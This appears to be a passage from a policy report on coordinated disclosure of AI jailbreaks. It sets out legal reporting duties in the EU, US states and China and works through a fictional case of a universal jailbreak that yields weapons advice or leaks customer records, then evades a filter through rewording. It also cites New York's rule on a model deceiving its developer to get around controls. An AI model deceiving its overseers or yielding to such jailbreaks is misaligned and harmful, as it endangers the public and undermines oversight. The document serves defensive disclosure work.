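The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death, grave harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty has applied since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but not this duty.

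The Act itself gives no number of days. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, does:

| What the model was involved in | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

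OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential.

A jailbreak that has hurt nobody isn't a serious incident under these definitions. But signatories have also promised to file a report with the AI Office explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and to update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards against weapons advice could well require an update. The update would go to the AI Office and not the public, so it needn't break an embargo.

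The AI Act also requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation current. Signatories to the code commit to answering requests for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A deployer could argue that a known way past the safeguards is a limitation it should hear about. But the Act protects confidential business information, and a developer could probably satisfy the duty with a general statement that safeguards sometimes fail. The documentation may therefore not warn deployers about a flaw under embargo.

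In the United States, state laws set a much higher bar. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one after someone has stolen or tampered with a model's parameters and the other after a developer has lost control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property. The fourth, which is the only one that doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

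These laws therefore don't cover the flaws that most need an embargo. If a researcher showed that a model gives usable weapons advice, the developer wouldn't have to report it to either state unless someone used the advice to cause harm on that scale. The developer wouldn't have to report an assistant that leaks a hospital's records either.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments to New York's law align it with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference for an embargo is the deadline, which in New York is 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California gives 15 days from discovery, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent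 risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but officials can pass the reports to other government bodies. California's officials must strongly consider the risks to cybersecurity and public safety before sharing a report, while New York's may consider those risks. Each state will also publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York.

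Both laws could be short-lived, because the US government has said it wants a federal framework that could override the states' separate rules (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

New York's law could also affect an embargo because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer may keep quiet about a jailbreak while it works on a fix, but it could be breaking the law if it advertises that its safeguards reliably block weapons advice while it holds a convincing report that they don't. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but such a report would make that exemption hard to claim.

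Repairing a flaw can also create a duty to publish. A developer that releases a substantially modified model in New York must publish a transparency report by the time of release, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. A model retrained to remove a serious flaw may count as substantially modified. The developer can redact details to protect public safety or its own security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. That description could alert attackers, so the parties should write it together with the advisory.

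Privacy law applies whenever a flaw has exposed personal data, regardless of any wider harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A developer that processes the data on a deployer's behalf must tell the deployer without undue delay. If a flaw leaks customer records, this duty is the most likely to force the developer to warn deployers before the agreed date.

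### China's two-day rule

China's rule on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. It gives a company that provides software or hardware in China two days to report a vulnerability in its product to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, even if no one has used the vulnerability in an attack. The company must also promptly tell users, including manufacturers further downstream, if they need to install a fix or take other measures. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team.

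The rule is the background to Alibaba's penalty in the Log4j case. An Alibaba engineer told Apache about the flaw in November 2021, but the ministry learned of it only in December, from others. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The two-day duty falls on a product's provider, and Apache provides Log4j, so it isn't clear that finding the flaw obliged Alibaba to report it to the ministry. Alibaba's own services may have contained the library, which would have given it a duty as a provider. Either way, the penalty gave other Chinese companies good reason to report flaws to the ministry early.

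The rule also bars researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the provider has a remedy, unless they have assessed the need with the provider and reported to the authorities. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. If the rule covers jailbreaks, a researcher in Shanghai could report one to an American developer but couldn't legally send the unpublished details to CERT/CC. It may not cover them, because it was written with ordinary software and hardware in mind.

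That uncertainty matters when a flaw transfers between models. CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case included DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If DeepSeek had treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability, it might have had to report it to the ministry within two days, which would have been seven weeks before publication. Other participants can't ask a company to break its country's law, but they can tell it later, or describe the problem to it without sharing the working prompt until a mitigation is ready.

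### Do early reports spread the secret?

In October 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the CRA, dozens of security experts signed an open letter objecting to its requirement to report unpatched vulnerabilities within 24 hours. They argued that the requirement would give dozens of government agencies a running list of ways to break into other people's systems, which intelligence services might use and foreign spies would try to steal. The experts wanted the reporting period to start when a mitigation became available. The final law exempted good-faith research but kept the 24-hour deadline.

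The objection is reasonable because a report on a product sold across the EU may go to 27 national response teams as well as ENISA. If each of these 28 bodies had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. At 0.1%, it would be about 3%. These rates are guesses, as before. A store of many unpatched flaws also attracts more determined attackers than a single vendor's inbox does.

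EU law lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other national teams for as long as strictly necessary, and names an ongoing coordinated disclosure as a reason to do so. If the team learned of the vulnerability through that disclosure, it may wait until the parties consent. In rarer cases, ENISA initially gets only an outline. For this, the manufacturer must indicate that attacks have stayed within one country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. A separate regulation, 2026/881, which Springlex (2026) reproduces, covers when a national team may delay sharing a report.

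The better argument for the CRA is that it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, so a leak reveals less than it would earlier in an embargo. That is a good defence against the general objection, but it is weaker for a flaw known only to the one careful group exploiting it. The safeguards also leave the decision to the national team, so a manufacturer can ask for a delay but can't insist on one.

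Developers can improve their chances by contacting the national team before any exploitation, so that it already knows about the embargo when a mandatory report arrives. For now they would have to do this directly. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, state that the new platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports and that researchers should also go to their national teams.

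### Legal protection for researchers

These reporting laws give little protection to the person who found the flaw. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security research, reviewed ten state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no new offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour, a rule that would protect good-faith, authorised research that uses a powerful model.

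Disclose.io warns, in what it labels its own inference, that the bills could indirectly hinder security research. Most of them require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Ordinary security research falls far below the thresholds of deaths or damage, but a developer that must show how it manages the risk has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. A researcher who uses a model to check someone's system with permission could lose access to it. Disclose.io concedes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted, so the laws may have made only a small difference.

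The wording varies, however. A bill in Michigan covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester with a signed contract. California's and New York's laws cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out most testing by people but could include an automated scanner working with permission. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access or access beyond what was authorised. That excludes authorised tests, although the developer can still block them.

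Someone who jailbreaks a model to report the flaw has a different problem, because the developer may not have authorised the test. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't bind the states or stop a company from suing, and its definition of security research fits a software bug better than a model that gives dangerous advice.

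The CRA encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt researchers from civil liability, but it doesn't require either. It does provide that notifying the authorities can't by itself increase anyone's liability, but this doesn't protect researchers from liability for the testing that led to the report.

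## A worked example: one jailbreak and three ways of reaching the model

The following case and its numbers are fictional. Developer A serves a model through its own API and lets people download the model's parameters. Of the model's users, 60% reach it through A's API, 30% through cloud hosts that serve a pinned version, and 10% through copies that other organisations have downloaded.

A researcher finds a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to help with many kinds of dangerous request. If a product built on the model can open customer records, the jailbreak can also get the product to reveal them. It works on models from two competitors, Developers B and C, as well. The researcher hasn't signed an NDA and has no evidence that anyone else knows about the jailbreak.

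### The schedule

| Day | What happens | Share of A's users protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends A the prompts, the model version and the route of access | 0% |
| 3 | A confirms the jailbreak; B, C and a coordinator receive it; everyone accepts an embargo until day 30 | 0% |
| 5 | A switches on a filter that stops 90% of test attempts on its API | 54% |
| 10 | A sends private notes to 40 high-stakes deployers | 54% |
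| 14 | The hosts install the filter | 81% |
| 30 | The parties publish the flaw's existence, its severity and the mitigations | 81% |
| 75 | A releases a retrained model | Up to 90% |

A can confirm a universal jailbreak in three days because it only has to run the researcher's prompts on a fixed set of harmful requests and count the successes. It also has to rate the severity. For hacking, it could use the draft 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 shutdown. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. Assessors can raise the total, for example if no mitigation is likely soon, but can't lower it.

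On day 3 the researcher is free to tell B and C directly. A researcher who found the jailbreak through a private bounty programme might not be, because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, the NDAs don't clearly allow participants to report a shared jailbreak to a second developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can exchange such information under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If C isn't a member, it depends on the researcher or the coordinator to tell it about the jailbreak. In the 2025 jailbreak case, CERT/CC notified the last company 33 days after the first five, which would be after publication in this schedule.

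The parties also need an end date for the embargo. Suppose A asks for day 60, B for day 45 and the researcher for day 30. CERT/CC recommends accepting the earliest proposal at once and treating the others as possible revisions. On day 3, the parties therefore set the end date at day 30, and A and B have to argue for more time while the embargo is running.

A should search its logs on day 3 as well. If it keeps customers' data for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, it can look back to 27 days before the report. If it waits until day 30, it will have deleted everything from before the report and may never learn whether someone else had already used the jailbreak.

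Day 5 is early for a filter, given that Anthropic spent up to 18 days on its Fable 5 classifier. A can move faster only by accepting a rough filter that blocks many harmless requests and improving it later. The coordinator tests the filter with rewritten versions of the jailbreak and withholds some of them from A, so that A can't pass by blocking only the examples it has seen.

The private notes go out on day 10 because some of the 40 deployers reach the model through hosts that won't have the filter for another four days. In the meantime, a clinic whose assistant can open patients' records can turn off that access. The notes describe the worst likely outcome and what to do, but leave out the prompt. They could still leak. If each deployer had a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week, which is only a guess, sending the notes to all 40 would add about an 11% chance of a leak before day 30.

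The hosts are ready on day 14, so the next 16 days mainly give B and C time to finish. If both finish by day 20, the parties should publish then.

The restriction ends on day 30, but the parties may still publish at different times. CERT/CC has found that participants often publish at their own pace and that this rarely causes trouble. It could cause trouble when a jailbreak works on three companies' models, because attackers who read the first company's detailed notice would turn to the other two. The parties should agree on an hour as well as a date for publishing.

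Most people running downloaded copies will first learn of the jailbreak from the public notice. A should give them a filter to run, preferably not the one that protects its API, because anyone with a filter on their own machine can keep trying new wordings, unobserved, until one gets through.

### Who is protected, and for how long

The filter on the API protects 90% of the 60% of users who reach the model that way, or 54% of all users. On the hosts, it protects 90% of another 30%, or 27%, which brings the total to 81%. The remaining 19% are the 9% for whom the filter fails and the 10% who use downloaded copies.

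Treating the 90% as a share of users is a simplification, because the filter stops 90% of test attempts and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding. A would probably notice 21 blocked requests from one account, but might not if they came through a deployer's product. The count also makes more sense for leaked records than for weapons advice, since someone who wants weapons advice can download a copy of the model.

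Retraining adds less protection than one might expect. This example assumes that the new model stops the jailbreak completely and that A moves all its API customers to it on day 75. If every hosted user also moves, 90% of users are protected, and the 10% on downloaded copies remain exposed. If no hosted user moves, 87% are protected, because the hosts' filter still works for most hosted users. But the hosts have to keep the filter running for as long as they serve the old version. If they remove it when the new model arrives and no hosted user has moved, only 60% are protected.

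*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, the project on legal protection for researchers, makes a similar point about the last 10%, warning that disclosure now has to account for fine-tuned copies that nobody controls. Some of the people running those copies will install the filter after day 30. If half of them did, and it worked as well as the others, another 4.5% of users would be protected.

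Multiplying the unprotected share by the number of days shows where time matters most. Up to day 75, the schedule leaves users exposed for the equivalent of about 21 days with no protection for anyone. More than half of that comes from the period after day 14, when only 19% are exposed. If the hosts had installed the filter on day 5, when A did, they would have saved 2.4 of those days, the same as finishing the retrained model 27 days sooner. A developer with spare engineers should probably first send some to help the hosts.

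This sum counts every day equally, but days after the public notice are likely to be worse because more attackers know about the flaw. The sum therefore somewhat understates the value of faster retraining. An early leak would have the opposite effect.

### If the details leak on day 12

Someone posts the jailbreak on a public forum on day 12. The API has its filter, but the hosts need two more days, so 46% of users are unprotected.

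Under CERT/CC's rules, the embargo ends without a vote as soon as information about the flaw is public. CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* also forbids the parties to propose or accept a new one, so A can't ask the rest of its customers to keep quiet until day 14. The coordinator's first job is to check that the post shows the same jailbreak.

If it is the same, A should publish its advice that day, saying that the filter covers the API, the hosts expect to have it by day 14, and deployers who use the hosts should disconnect sensitive tools until then. According to CERT/CC, even acknowledging that a fix is under way helps deployers adjust. Each host has to decide whether to suspend the pinned version for two days, and B and C have to decide whether to switch on unfinished filters. A should also rate the severity again, because the leak can raise the rating even though the model hasn't changed.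 On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers can get it, and a public one scores the maximum.

Staying silent until day 14 so that the hosts can finish would be a mistake. It would leave their customers with no filter and no reason to disconnect anything while attackers had the prompt. PHP's maintainers did hold their patch for the distributors, but they told everyone that a fix was coming.

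A might also spend the day looking for a leaker. Forty deployers heard about the flaw two days earlier, so they are obvious suspects, but someone else may have found the jailbreak independently. CERT/CC advises against punishing people who seem to have leaked, and finding a leaker wouldn't protect anyone that day.

### If Developer C isn't ready on day 30

A and B have filters that pass the coordinator's test by day 30. C doesn't and asks for 30 more days. The participants decide together, and the old date stands unless they agree to a new one.

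C argues that a public notice will send attackers to the one model without a filter. That may justify holding back the method, but C's deployers need the notice most, because disconnecting a tool is their only protection. The parties should publish the flaw's existence and the advice on day 30, name C as affected, and hold back the method for up to 14 days if C can show that its filter is improving.

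A coordinator can publish without every company's cooperation. CERT/CC did so in 2025, listing six of the seven companies as "Unknown" because they had sent no statement. It listed DeepSeek, which had sent one, as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although its notice also includes DeepSeek among the services that jailbreak worked on. A listed status may simply repeat the company's own claim, so the notice should also give the coordinator's own test result for C.

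Moving everyone's date to day 60 without evidence of progress from C would be a bad decision. So would omitting C's name from the notice to spare it embarrassment, because C's customers would conclude that they were safe. A could also do harm by publishing the full method on day 30 to show how well its own filter works. If the three developers gave up on a joint date, outsiders might mistake one shared flaw for three unrelated ones, as Constantin says people did with the incidents at Irregular's clients.

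### If the filter fails on day 35

Five days after the notice, a second researcher privately shows A that a reworded jailbreak gets past the filter. The coordinator repeats its test and finds that the filter now stops only 30% of attempts. The share of protected users falls from 81% to 27%. Some deployers are worse off than they were before day 30, because they read that a filter was in place and reconnected their tools.

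If nothing improved until the retrained model arrived on day 75, the failure would add the equivalent of almost 22 days with no protection for anyone, more than the whole original schedule. Widening the filter within a week would avoid most of that but cause more false alarms.

The flaw is already public, so a new embargo on it would make no sense. The new wording is arguably a separate finding, and keeping it private for a few days seems reasonable as long as deployers are told immediately that they can't rely on the filter. A decides how far to widen the filter, the hosts decide when to install the new version, and the coordinator judges whether it passes. Each deployer decides whether to disconnect its tools again. A will feel pressure to release the retrained model early, at the risk of missing a new flaw.

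A worse response would be to block the new wording, mark the report as resolved and leave the old notice unchanged. A researcher says something like this has happened. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, he reported two working jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he tried one of them again with identical prompts, and it worked. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his reports. He calls the jailbreak Inception, which is also the name of one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 notice. This is his account, and a jailbreak that works once may fail most other times. But a developer could show whether an old jailbreak still works, with little effort, by rerunning its prompts against every new version and publishing the success rate.

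A also has reason to hurry because it keeps logs for 30 days. On day 35, they go back to day 5, when the filter went live. Each day A waits after that, it loses a day of evidence about who got past the filter.

### A checklist for outsiders

FIRST's guidelines for cases with many vendors include building trust and communicating clearly, which are not visible from outside. Outsiders can see the public notice, its dates and, if they test the model themselves, whether the mitigation works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which would let people compare embargoes. Without such figures, an outsider can still ask the questions below. A long wait for a retrained model shouldn't count against the parties if the answers are otherwise good.

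- Does the notice give the date of the report, the dates on which each developer and host heard, and the date on which each mitigation went live? CERT/CC's 2025 notice shows when the companies heard, but not when they changed their services.
- Did all the developers known to share the flaw hear within a few days of one another?
- Did the parties set an end date at the start? If they moved it, do they explain who asked and what progress justified the change?
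- Did someone other than the developer test the mitigation, using wordings the developer hadn't seen, and publish the result?
- Does the notice deal separately with the API, each host and downloaded copies, and admit which users are still exposed?
- Could a deployer follow the advice on the day it appeared, without knowing the prompt?
- Did the developer search its logs for the technique, and does it say how far back they went?
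- If the details leaked or a mitigation failed, how many hours passed before deployers had new advice?
- Has anyone rerun the original prompts since the developer declared the flaw fixed?
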